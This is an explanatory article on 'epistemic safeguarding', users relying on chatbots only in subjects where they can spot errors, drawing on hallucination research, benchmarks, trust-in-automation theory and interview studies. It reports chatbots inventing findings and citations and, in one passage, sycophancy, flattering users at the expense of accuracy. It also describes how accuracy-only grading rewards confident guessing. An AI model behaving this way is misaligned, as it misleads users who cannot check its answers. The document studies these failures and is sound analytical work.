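# Epistemic safeguarding: relying on chatbots only where you can check the answers

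## Why chatbot answers are hard to judge, and what calibrated trust means

Epistemic safeguarding is a user's decision to rely on a chatbot only in subjects where the user can check its answers. A student who knows chemistry well and history badly might ask a chatbot about titration but not about the Congress of Vienna. The name comes from a study of secondary school students posted in December 2025. The strategy responds to a practical problem. Chatbots give right and wrong answers in the same confident prose, and a reader new to the subject has little basis for telling them apart. Most research on this problem covers chatbot errors and people's trust in machines generally, and addresses the strategy only indirectly.

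In April 2026 Sam Illingworth, a researcher who writes a newsletter about AI, asked the chatbot Claude to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018 (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*). According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper actually reports on poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester for people living with mental health needs and one in Bristol for asylum seekers and refugees. Illingworth and Jack read the participants' poems to learn what they knew and thought about environmental change. They did not study memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper. The summary also had the year wrong.

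Illingworth noticed the error only because the paper was his. The summary read like an abstract, and a precise figure makes a sentence seem as though somebody has checked it. One anecdote is not enough to judge how often this happens, and Illingworth adds that in his own use chatbots have since become much better and have almost stopped inventing references. He now finds summaries of real sources that claim more than the sources do, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause. These errors are probably harder to catch than an invented statistic, since most of the surrounding text is true.

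### Hallucination

The invented finding is a hallucination, the usual word for chatbot output that is false but plausible. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces hallucinations to two stages in the making of a large language model, the kind of program that underlies a chatbot. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which already creates statistical pressure towards plausible falsehoods. Later, developers judge the model by tests that count only correct answers, which rewards guessing. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), compares the model to a student facing a hard exam.

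Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model has a probability *p* of guessing right, its expected score is *p* for guessing and zero for declining to answer, so guessing gives a higher expected score however small *p* is. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the expected score for guessing is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is above zero only when *p* is above one half.

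Researchers disagree, at least in their wording, about whether hallucinations can be eliminated. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite theoretical work according to which no model can be correct on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. The two positions are compatible. A model that declines whenever it is unsure can avoid most falsehoods, but it is less useful to the person asking.

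Fluent wording doesn't show whether a chatbot's answer is correct, because a model can learn to write fluently about a topic without learning the facts. It has seen a vast number of abstracts and can imitate their style on any topic, but the result of a particular paper may have appeared in its training text only once, or never. Ryser and colleagues review experiments in which people still found well-structured, fluent output more trustworthy, whether or not it was true, and in which people trusted answers with references even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant.

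A real citation can mislead too. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that described SimpleQA, a set of test questions, as covering time-sensitive knowledge, and cited the paper that introduced it. That paper requires that the answers should not change over time, but a reader would learn this only by opening it. When Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check about 120 such claims from ten chatbot responses, the work took around ten hours because the students first had to understand the cited papers.

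People's own reports are a poor guide to how many chatbot errors go unnoticed. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 68% said they had come across hallucinations, and more than half of that group had recognised them by the poor quality of the content. Another 14% did not know whether they had come across any. These reports count only the errors people noticed, so Illingworth's 27% would have been missed if the poetry paper had been someone else's.

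### How often current models are wrong

The rate depends heavily on the questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of hard factual questions in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were right barely more often than wrong.

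A year later the results are much better, even though Artificial Analysis has removed the questions that had become too easy. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The gap between the two numbers implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and gave no answer, or only a partial one, to the other 10%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Its published figures imply about 59% right, 5% wrong and more than a third without a full answer. When Gemini 4 Carbon gave a full answer, it was wrong about one time in fourteen, against about one in four for Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore safer for somebody who cannot check the answers, although it gets fewer questions right, because it declines more often.

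The same page lists a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined. Fable 5.1's rate is roughly 22 out of 32, or 69%, but this does not mean that 69% of its answers are false.

Other tests give higher and lower numbers. Fan and colleagues put 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and coding to various models, had another model ask follow-up questions, and required citations. The strongest system they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, made unsupported claims about 30% of the time with web search and about 60% without it. Opus 4.5 is old by late-2026 standards. The test is also severe, because it deliberately uses obscure material and counts a claim as hallucinated if its citation fails, even if the claim is true. Fan and colleagues note that models of the same period did far better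 on easier questions: GPT-5 with web search got 95% of SimpleQA's short questions right, and the error rate in long answers on well-documented topics could fall to about 1%.

In programming, a common chatbot error is to recommend a software package, a ready-made piece of code, that does not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The best of the five did about as well on this narrow task as the best model of 2024.

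Everyday questions are easier than most of these, but few error rates for them have been published. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5, a 2025 model, made incorrect claims 4.5% of the time and that 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. About one in five responses from the older GPT-4o had a major error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, a newer model, made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors, but OpenAI warns that these cases are far more error-prone than normal use. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the system card has "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omits even the number of test items. Outsiders therefore cannot use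 the improvement to work out an error rate for ordinary questions.

Accuracy also varies by subject, though the evidence is messy. When Artificial Analysis launched its benchmark, no single model led in all six fields, so a model's overall rank is an unreliable guide to its rank in law or health. The firm's current chart of results by field adjusts the scores within each field to compare models, so it can show which model is best at law but not whether a given model is better at law than at medicine. Obscurity also matters. Fan and colleagues found that the type of knowledge a question calls for affects the hallucination rate, and they cite earlier work in which models erred more about things that lack a Wikipedia page. Even within law, a chatbot may be dependable on the main doctrines of contract but poor on a minor appeal ruling.

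A second fault is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A chatbot's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the user is right. OpenAI says it worked to reduce both sycophancy and hallucination in GPT-5.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Engineers were studying how people cope with fallible machines long before chatbots. The standard account is *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See that draws on work about autopilots, ships and factories. They define trust as an attitude, the belief that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Reliance is a behaviour, which in the case of a chatbot means acting on its output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is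 no time to engage it, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

People can also rely on someone or something without trusting it. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, describes a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. A client who knows this has good reason to rely on the adviser without trusting him. Pritchard, a philosopher, uses the case to distinguish trust in people from reliance, but thinks that trust in objects consists largely of reliance. Lee and See separate attitude from behaviour for machines too. Their usage suits epistemic safeguarding better, because the strategy is a rule about reliance. Someone who follows it can think poorly of chatbots in general and still use one wherever they can check its answers themselves.

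Pritchard also argues that generative AI does not deserve trust of either sort, even if it is highly accurate. Nobody should trust a parachute that opens 99% of the time but is so badly made that it nearly fails on every jump. By this standard, a high success rate is never enough, because failure could still happen easily. This may be the right test for whether a chatbot's answer amounts to knowledge, which is Pritchard's main concern, but it is less useful to someone deciding which answers to look up. That person needs to know how much more dependable the system is on one task than on another.

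Lee and See allow for such degrees. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to overreliance, which means accepting wrong output. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. The opposite error, which Lee and See call distrust and later writers call undertrust, leads to underreliance, which means rejecting correct output. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

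Being wary of automation in general does not ensure calibrated trust. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53% of its failures, compared with 19% for those who scored low. The finding surprised researchers in the field. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to each situation.

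Two further properties describe how finely people make that adjustment. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. With poor resolution, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Specificity is whether people trust the right part of the system at the right time. A person with high functional specificity trusts each function of a machine according to how well it works, while a person with low functional specificity has a single level of trust for the whole machine. Temporal specificity is how well trust matches changes in capability over time and between situations.

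Functional specificity matters most for a chatbot, as an invented example shows. A user asks 100 questions, 50 on school biology and 50 on tenancy law. The chatbot is right 98% of the time in biology and 70% of the time in law, so it gives 49 right answers and 1 wrong one in biology, and 35 right and 15 wrong in law. Overall it is right 84% of the time. Suppose the user trusts every answer at exactly 84%. That trust is perfectly calibrated on average but off by 14 points in each subject. If the user accepts answers from any source that seems at least 80% reliable, they accept all 16 errors, 15 of them about law. If they require 90%, they reject all 100 answers, including 49 correct ones about biology. If their trust instead matches the chatbot's accuracy in each subject, either threshold leads them to accept the biology answers and reject the law answers. They then accept one error and lose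 35 correct answers about law.

In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 11% of participants described consciously changing their level of trust with the situation. One relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but not for important and complex questions, writing that "especially in areas where I have no knowledge myself, I would never trust ChatGPT". That is close to epistemic safeguarding, although the term does not appear in the study and most of the adjustments participants described depended more on the stakes of a question than on their knowledge of the subject.

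The user in the example also knew the chatbot's accuracy in each subject, which real users don't. Lee and See list three kinds of information that can support trust in a system: its performance so far, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. Few chatbot users can judge the process, and the purpose, to answer nearly anything, is the same for every subject, so most users have only performance to go on. In biology, a user who knows the material will recognize the wrong answer and can keep a rough score. In tenancy law, the same user sees fifty well-written answers, cannot pick out the fifteen bad ones, and may well conclude that the chatbot is as good at law as it is at biology.

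## What epistemic safeguarding is, and the student study that named it

Epistemic safeguarding ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge) is the strategy of relying on a chatbot only for subjects where you can spot its wrong answers. For example, someone who can spot them in biology but not in tenancy law can keep using the chatbot for biology and stop relying on it for tenancy law. Tryfon Sivenas, an education researcher in Athens, named the strategy in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), a study of what Greek students thought of chatbots, how anxious AI made them and how they dealt with a chatbot's errors. Many of the students planned to deal with errors partly by dividing their subjects in roughly this way.

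### The Greek classroom study

In September and October 2025, 109 sixteen-year-olds at three high schools near Athens spent about eight hours over three days learning about and using ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-5 at the time. The sessions were part of Technology, a course in the Greek national curriculum. Only 34 students had used generative AI before.

After an hour's introduction and some free exploration, the students worked through seven tasks. They looked up a topic of their choice, wrote a CV for an imaginary summer job, summarised a document and a video, generated an image, and had the chatbot write a quiz on a school subject they found hard. In the last task they picked a difficult concept, such as quadratic equations, and asked for explanations suited to children aged 7, 10 and 14.

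The students also had a lesson on hallucinations. Sivenas showed them wrong answers ChatGPT had given to factual questions, including invented science and mistakes in history and geography. The students then asked ChatGPT the same questions and looked up the correct answers. Finally, they tried to catch it hallucinating on a topic they chose. This exercise may have encouraged the strategy, because errors about a football club you follow are much easier to spot than errors about one you have never heard of.

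All 109 students filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI and their anxieties about it. Their average attitude was slightly positive, at 3.24 on a five-point scale. They agreed most that AI makes life more convenient (3.65) and least that they would choose a job in the field (2.58). Anxiety about learning to use AI averaged 3.09 on a seven-point scale. A second anxiety score, labelled "job replacement", averaged 4.07, although two of its three questions are about whether AI will make people dependent or lazy. Students who had used ChatGPT before were more positive than those who hadn't (3.57 against 3.09) but not significantly less anxious, and attitudes and anxiety were almost uncorrelated. The questionnaire didn't cover which subjects the students would use a chatbot for, so none of these numbers measures epistemic safeguarding.

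The evidence for the strategy comes from eight- to ten-minute interviews with 36 student volunteers. They talked about what ChatGPT was good for, what worried them about it and how they planned to use it. Sivenas analysed the answers by a standard method of labelling passages, connecting related labels and building a few main themes from them. Sivenas identified four benefits and three drawbacks. The most common benefit, which 29 students mentioned, was "generating new knowledge".

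The strategy appears within that theme. Having seen ChatGPT make mistakes, students preferred to ask about topics they already knew something about, so that they could judge the answers and ignore misleading ones. Seven students still expected to learn new things from ChatGPT and did not question what it told them. Sivenas writes that "many" students reported the strategy but gives no separate count. The closest figure is 29, the number of students who saw ChatGPT as a way to expand their knowledge. It is unclear whether the seven uncritical students are among the 29. If they are, at most 22 students in this theme can have described the strategy.

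Twenty-one students worried about accuracy, the most common drawback they mentioned. All 21 had read the notice under the chat box that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but 20 thought it might refer to calculations rather than facts. Nine students said that answers needed checking, which could take a lot of time. Students can avoid much of that work by keeping to topics they already know.

Sivenas paraphrases the students' accounts of the strategy, quoting only the phrase "knew something about". Sivenas also reports that students often asked ChatGPT to clarify things they partly understood, with requests such as "explain it like I'm seven years old", and treats this as a sign that they were deepening existing knowledge. But the last classroom task had told them to make almost exactly that request, so these requests are weak evidence of a habit.

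If students keep to topics they know because they can spot errors there, each has in effect marked out an area where a wrong answer is unlikely to fool them. Sivenas calls these areas "safe knowledge zones" and defines epistemic safeguarding as deliberately confining the chatbot to them. The zones are an interpretation of these interviews, and the paper does not report any student listing which subjects fell inside or outside their own. It also does not test whether the zones were safe, and a student who knows something about a topic may still miss errors in it.

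The study shows that some sixteen-year-olds, just after a lesson on hallucinations, say they will use a chatbot only for topics they already know. The description of the lesson doesn't include this advice, so the students probably thought of it themselves. The study cannot show how common the strategy is, because the interviewees volunteered and there was no comparison group without the lesson. It also recorded only intentions, and a student who plans to avoid ChatGPT for history may change their mind the night before a history essay is due. Sivenas acknowledges that the concept is preliminary and could turn out to be a beginner's habit, and suggests following students for a school year.

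Seeing a hallucination can quickly change what people say about chatbots. Ryser and colleagues' survey of German-speaking users included an example, and some participants seem to have lost trust in chatbots while filling it in. "Damn, now I have even less trust," one wrote. The Greek students had seen several examples and gone looking for more, so they may have been at their most cautious when interviewed.

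An earlier Greek study found the same habit before it had a name. Sivenas and Maragkaki (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Secondary Education*, report on 45 students aged 16 and 17 who tried ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, in May 2024. Before the session, 42 of them believed that it never made errors. Afterwards, 33 wrote that they would use it to discuss topics they knew fully or partly, because they had realised it could be wrong, while 13 would use it for new knowledge without considering the possibility of error. (These total 46, so the groups overlap.) This is a more direct count of the habit than anything in the later study. However, the two studies share a lead researcher, a region and much of their lesson plan, including a demonstration that ChatGPT makes mistakes, so the earlier result adds only modest evidence that the habit exists outside these classrooms.

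### A definition in four conditions

The phrase "safe knowledge zones" leaves some cases open. For example, it does not settle whether a subject is safe if the user knows nothing about it but owns a good reference book. A more exact definition has four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The user sets the limit, and not a school, an employer or the company behind the chatbot.
2. The user sets it before asking, and not in response to a suspicious answer.
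3. The limit applies to whole subjects, and not to single answers or kinds of output.
4. The user's reason for the limit is that they can check answers themselves in the subjects they allow and cannot do so in the others.

The third condition separates the strategy from the more common caution of checking answers whatever the subject. In a survey of chatbot users, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found that 68.0% always verified factual content, 51.6% numbers and 36.6% creative ideas. Someone who checks every number in every subject is being careful, but has not ruled any subject out. A subject can be as narrow as the user likes, such as the tax rules for one kind of pension, as long as the user makes a single decision for all the questions in it.

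The fourth condition is about the user's reason, and the user may be mistaken. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying AI output, but they reported less growth in their ability to judge whether it was accurate. One said, "my judgment is not yet that strong". A student who overrates their knowledge of chemistry and relies on a chatbot only for chemistry is still practising epistemic safeguarding, but it doesn't protect them much.

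A historian of the Hanseatic League, the medieval trading network of northern Europe, might ask a chatbot only about the League. If she does so because she would notice a mistake there, she meets all four conditions. If she would also accept an answer about Ming China but has never needed one, she has set no limit and is just asking about her work. Her chat history would look the same in both cases, so researchers cannot identify epistemic safeguarding from usage records alone. They also need to know why people stay within a subject, or what they do when they need an answer outside it.

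A programmer who runs generated code in a language he does not know is a harder case. Suppose he wants a script that adds up invoices by month. He cannot read the code, but he can run it on last year's invoices, whose totals he already has. The invoices are his familiar domain, so he will notice a wrong total. He would probably not notice if the script also uploaded the invoices to somebody else's server, or if it failed on a date format that did not occur last year. If he has decided in advance to accept only code whose results he can judge, he is close to epistemic safeguarding for the results, although "code I can run" is more a kind of task than a subject. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) quotes a computer science student who trusts ChatGPT for debugging because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". That is a good argument about the original bug, but it does not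 cover a new bug that the fix introduces.

A patient who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug and then reads the official leaflet is not practising the strategy. The patient has ruled nothing out and is checking one answer afterwards against a source. The fourth condition counts only what users can judge from their own knowledge or see for themselves, as the programmer sees the totals. If looking things up also counted, the strategy would allow almost any subject with a reference work and so exclude very little. The patient's approach may well be safer than relying on memory in a familiar subject, and it can be combined with the strategy. Someone who relies on chatbots only in familiar subjects can still ask about a drug to find out what to look up, as long as they act on the leaflet.

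It can be hard to tell which approach a person is taking. The participant in Ryser and colleagues' survey who would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in unfamiliar areas also reported following the patient's method, using chatbots "for all areas of my life" and being more likely to verify an answer the less they could judge it from their own knowledge.

A student who avoids chatbots because of school rules meets neither the first condition nor the fourth, since the school set the limit and the student's reason is obedience. One of Ryser and colleagues' participants, who kept ChatGPT out of their studies because "I want to do my work myself", fails to meet only the fourth. This person chose the limit themselves, in advance, and applied it to a whole area of life, but did so for the sake of independence. They would presumably keep to it even if ChatGPT never made a mistake, whereas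 epistemic safeguarding would then have no purpose.

### Similar habits among adults

The closest match outside Greece comes from software companies in Brazil. In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) analysed interviews with thirteen interns and junior developers about how they decide between using AI and doing a task by hand. Their main criterion was whether they could check the result, which mattered more than deadlines or the difficulty of the task. An engineer in her first year on the job said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". She added that she would never use it for something she had never done, because she would not know whether the result was right.

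This is in some ways better evidence than the Greek interviews, because the developers were describing their current work and had not just had a lesson on hallucinations. A second interviewer, working on a related topic, conducted four of the interviews, and these fitted the categories Bastos and Ribeiro had built from the first nine. But the sample is tiny and came from a personal network and LinkedIn. The developers' descriptions of themselves are also doubtful, since another theme in the interviews was that the newcomers denied being dependent on AI themselves. And the developers mostly divided their work by task, so only some of them may have had a limit that covered whole subjects.

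Workers in small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria described both the habit and its opposite. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people at 21 firms between July and October 2023. All of them used generative AI for work at least three times a week, so the sample leaves out people who had decided against it. A trainer in the Nigerian power sector warned that outside your own expertise "you cannot review it, you cannot check", and recommended using AI within your field. This is almost exactly the fourth condition, stated as advice. The trainer seems to have acted consistently with it at least once, when they had a chatbot draft 25 exam questions, with answers, for a course in their own field.

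A partner in a Nigerian contracting and supplies firm did the reverse, using AI to help write a joint proposal in an area where they had "no deep experience or understanding". The partner said that it let them contribute "far far beyond" what many people with experience had managed. If that is right, it counts seriously against the strategy, because a chatbot may help most where the user knows least. Abdulhamid and colleagues call the case ambiguous, since a person with little expertise cannot easily tell a well-phrased proposal from a correct one. The only assessment of the proposal is the partner's own, and the partner, like the user with fifty well-written answers about tenancy law, could not easily check whether the text was correct.

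Lawyers at a Kenyan firm were cautious for a different reason. One partner refused to rely on chatbots for legal research because their information was out of date and their output on Kenya was "really Americanised". An associate recalled a team exercise in which the law that a chatbot quoted raised "a lot of red flags". Law was the subject these people could check best, and checking showed them that the chatbots of 2023 were bad at Kenyan law. Being able to check answers is a reason to use a chatbot for a subject, but the checks can also give the user reason to stop. Other interviewees set limits by the type of task or the stakes, for instance by using Google for facts or making financial decisions themselves.

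People who know where they can check a chatbot's answers may still rely on it where they can't. *Perceptions and Earliest Experiences of Medical Students and Faculty With ChatGPT* (Abouammoh, Alhasan and colleagues, 2025) reports on two discussion groups held at a Saudi medical school in April 2023, one with six teachers and one with six students. A teacher of family medicine said that she was highly qualified in research and could filter what ChatGPT said about it. She was less well versed in medical education, where she said, "I take for granted whatever output from ChatGPT". She knew which subject she could judge, but still described the unquestioning reliance that epistemic safeguarding is meant to prevent.

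The paper lists her as a non-user of ChatGPT, and elsewhere in the discussion she was one of its sharpest critics. In this remark, she may have been describing what she would do, or admitting a weakness to make a point about the need for background knowledge. Another student agreed that he could judge or doubt an answer because he already had an idea of what he was looking for. The students generally did not want ChatGPT as a primary source, especially on new topics, though some thought it was an ideal starting point for new topics.

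Probably few people use this strategy alone. According to *From AI literacy to cognitive AI safety*, people who know a lot about AI do not check everything. Familiarity with the subject is only one factor in what they check, along with the stakes, the effort involved and whether they will be held personally accountable.

Some people instead avoid using chatbots on topics they know well. *Sword and Shield* (2025), a study of how people use chatbots to deal with disinformation, describes a participant who "would not want to use the chatbot at all" on a familiar topic, because it was unlikely to offer anything new. This is a reasonable objection to epistemic safeguarding, though somebody who strictly avoided chatbots on both familiar and unfamiliar topics would never use one. The strategy is most useful for subjects that a person knows well enough to recognise a wrong answer but not well enough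 to already know the right one. The historian may have forgotten the date of a treaty but would recognise it at once, and the junior engineer may be able to write a piece of code herself but need an afternoon to do it.

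## How it differs from other ways of adjusting trust in automated systems

Epistemic safeguarding is one of several ways to limit the damage from a machine that is sometimes wrong. A user can also avoid the machine, check every answer, or take more care when a mistake would be serious. These habits overlap, and one person may have several. They differ in what the user varies, what prompts the change, which errors it guards against and what the user gives up. Nearly all the evidence concerns the other habits, although a few of the people interviewed described something close to epistemic safeguarding.

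### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into four categories. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to miss its failures. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without proper regard for the people who will work with the result. A modern example of abuse would be an employer who made staff use a chatbot for work they could not check. Epistemic safeguarding would not help those staff, because they could not limit their own use of the chatbot.

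According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and designers often fail to allow for how rare the real danger is. Suppose a detector runs for 100,000 hours, 100 of which contain a fault. It catches 99 of the faults, but it also goes off by mistake in 1% of the normal hours. That makes 999 false alarms, or about ten for each real one, and operators may start to ignore the detector even though it hardly ever misses a fault. A lesson on hallucinations could have a similar effect. The Greek students in Sivenas's study saw a collection of ChatGPT answers chosen because they were wrong, which could easily have given them too low an opinion of its accuracy on ordinary questions.

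Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, define disuse as failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would bring the largest gains or smallest losses. Avoiding a machine is therefore not always disuse. They define misuse as relying on an aid when ignoring it would be better.

They also describe experiments in which disuse by this definition was common. Students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. After each decision, they saw a computer aid's answer. At the end, they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons for their own correct answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen pictures. Even among students who had learned that the aid did far better than they did, 81% chose their own answers. In one of the experiments,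 nearly a quarter of the participants explained that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Some gave a reason unrelated to accuracy, that it was fairer to be paid for their own work.

Dzindolet and colleagues propose that people decide whether to use an aid by comparing its apparent reliability with their own, which they tend to overrate. If so, we would expect people to hand over the tasks they are worst at. Epistemic safeguarding tells them to do the opposite and use the chatbot in the subjects they know best. Dzindolet's students were comparing how well they and the aid could produce an answer, whereas epistemic safeguarding depends on how well people can recognise a wrong one.

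A student who overrates their eyesight therefore uses the soldier detector too little, while one who overrates their chemistry uses the chatbot too much, because they rely on it in a subject where they will miss its mistakes. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists misjudging how useful each option is among the causes of both misuse and disuse. Another cause is not realising that there is a choice between using the machine and doing the task by hand.

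### Aversion and appreciation

People can also lose trust in a machine after seeing it fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied people who chose between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster. Seeing the algorithm perform made people less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

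The Greek students also became more cautious after seeing errors, so epistemic safeguarding may begin in the same way. But algorithm aversion lowers a person's confidence in the algorithm as a whole. After seeing ChatGPT invent a battle, a student with pure algorithm aversion would stop asking it about chemistry too, while a student who practises epistemic safeguarding would stop asking only about history. The second student keeps more of the benefit, provided they can catch the mistakes in chemistry.

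In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. People might like using chatbots on familiar subjects partly for the same reason, because they can correct an answer instead of having to accept or reject it whole. This is a guess, though, since the experiments were about forecasts.

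Other experiments found the opposite. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report six in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the advice. If you guess that a parcel weighs 10 kg, hear the advice "14 kg" and settle on 12 kg, you have moved halfway, for a score of 0.5. Participants gave the algorithm more weight even though they could not see how it worked and people generally give advice too little weight.

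Algorithm appreciation guards against the user's own mistakes but leads the user to accept more of the algorithm's. The same person can show both appreciation and aversion, since people can expect a lot from a machine until they see it fail. Before starting the soldier task, students predicted that a computer aid would make about 14 errors in 200 pictures and a human aid about 46. Lee and See describe research in which people who expected perfect automation stopped using it when it turned out to be imperfect. Most of the students Sivenas and Maragkaki taught in 2024 had also thought ChatGPT was infallible, but many reacted more mildly and planned to use it only for subjects they knew at least partly.

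Adults who use chatbots often react even more mildly. In the survey of German-speaking users by Ryser and colleagues, 49% said that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Unchanged trust could still be cautious, since one participant had been "very skeptical from the beginning" and only six expressed unrestricted trust. Lower trust did not always reduce use. One participant whom hallucinations had made "a bit suspicious" was using ChatGPT as much as before, while another had gone back to ordinary web searches.

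*Where Information Comes From*, a report by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), describes similar patience among people interviewed in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly. Well over half had received inaccurate information from a chatbot at least once, but this did not put them off. They would gently tell the chatbot to correct itself, but had no such patience with news articles. CNTI suggests that people give chatbots a second chance because they can talk back to them. The sample excluded anyone who had given up on chatbots, so it cannot show how many people do.

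### Epistemic vigilance

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues use the term epistemic vigilance for the ways people guard against being misinformed by others. People assess the source, such as whether a speaker is competent and honest, and the content, especially whether a claim fits with what they already believe. *Talking and Thinking with AI* notes that vigilance can be intuitive and automatic, and that overly suspicious listeners miss valuable information.

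It also describes settings in which vigilance works badly because the usual cues, such as a speaker's face, tone of voice, reputation and track record, are missing or unreliable. A chatbot in a text window has no face, its tone is much the same whether it is right or wrong, and its reputation covers every subject at once. The user has to judge the content of the answer, which they can do only by comparing it with something they already know. Epistemic safeguarding can be seen as a response to this problem, since it confines the chatbot to subjects where the user can make that comparison.

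Epistemic safeguarding is a decision about a whole subject, made before asking, whereas vigilance applies to single claims after somebody has made them and often involves no deliberate decision.

CNTI's interviews, in which people shared their screens and talked through what they were doing, show what vigilance looks like in practice. People sometimes checked an answer because it contradicted their assumptions, and many said they checked only when their gut told them something was off. One person asked about upcoming college football games and noticed that the chatbot had given last year's schedule. Someone who did not follow football would probably have accepted it. People did less to check answers that felt right, so this kind of vigilance offers little protection when the user and the chatbot make the same mistake.

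Some interviewees replaced the missing cues with a new one, taking the presence of linked sources as proof that an answer was accurate, usually without opening them. One American said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". This is close to vigilance about the source, but it fails if the source does not support the answer.

### Adjusting to the stakes

In CNTI's interviews, the other main reason people checked answers was high stakes. People who asked about legal procedures or their rights confirmed the answers with government sites or law firms. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 11% consciously adjusted their trust to the situation, and a quarter said they decided whether to verify an answer based on what might happen if it was wrong. Both figures come from what people chose to mention in answer to open questions, so they may understate how common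 these habits are.

One participant said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but lowered the figure to 70–80% when the information had to be correct. The participant probably meant that they were less willing to act on the answer without checking it, which makes sense. Taken literally, the lower figure would be a mistake, because a chatbot does not become less accurate when more depends on its answer. Suppose an answer has a probability *e* of being wrong, a wrong answer would waste *L* minutes, and a check that reliably exposes errors takes *c* minutes. Checking is worthwhile when *e* × *L* is greater than *c*. Higher stakes make checking more worthwhile because they increase *L* without changing *e*. If one answer in twenty is wrong and a check takes ten minutes, checking is worthwhile when an error would waste more than 200 minutes.

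Knowing the subject mainly lowers *c*, because an expert can often check an answer just by reading it. A rule based on stakes can therefore conflict with one based on knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about opera and wants the year of a premiere for a pub quiz can rely on the chatbot's answer under a rule based on stakes, but not under epistemic safeguarding. A pharmacist can ask about a dose under epistemic safeguarding because they know the subject, but under a rule based on stakes they should look the dose up anyway.

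Some people consider both the stakes and their own familiarity with the subject. An American in CNTI's study said that they relied fully on chatbots only for things they didn't much care about, and that otherwise they had at least some background knowledge to judge the answer. The participant in Ryser and colleagues' survey who would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in unfamiliar areas followed a similar rule. Combining the two seems better than using either alone, since it avoids wasting effort on trivia and still takes account of what the user can notice.

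Not everyone adjusts their trust to the stakes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Kapania and colleagues in which people in India often treated AI judgements as correct and safe whatever the consequences. The study predates ChatGPT, and the Indian participants in CNTI's interviews did check some important answers, so the finding may not apply to today's chatbot users.

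### Checking answer by answer

A more demanding approach is to use the chatbot for any subject but check each answer before acting on it. This guards against any error a check can expose, including errors in subjects the user does not know, but it takes time for every answer.

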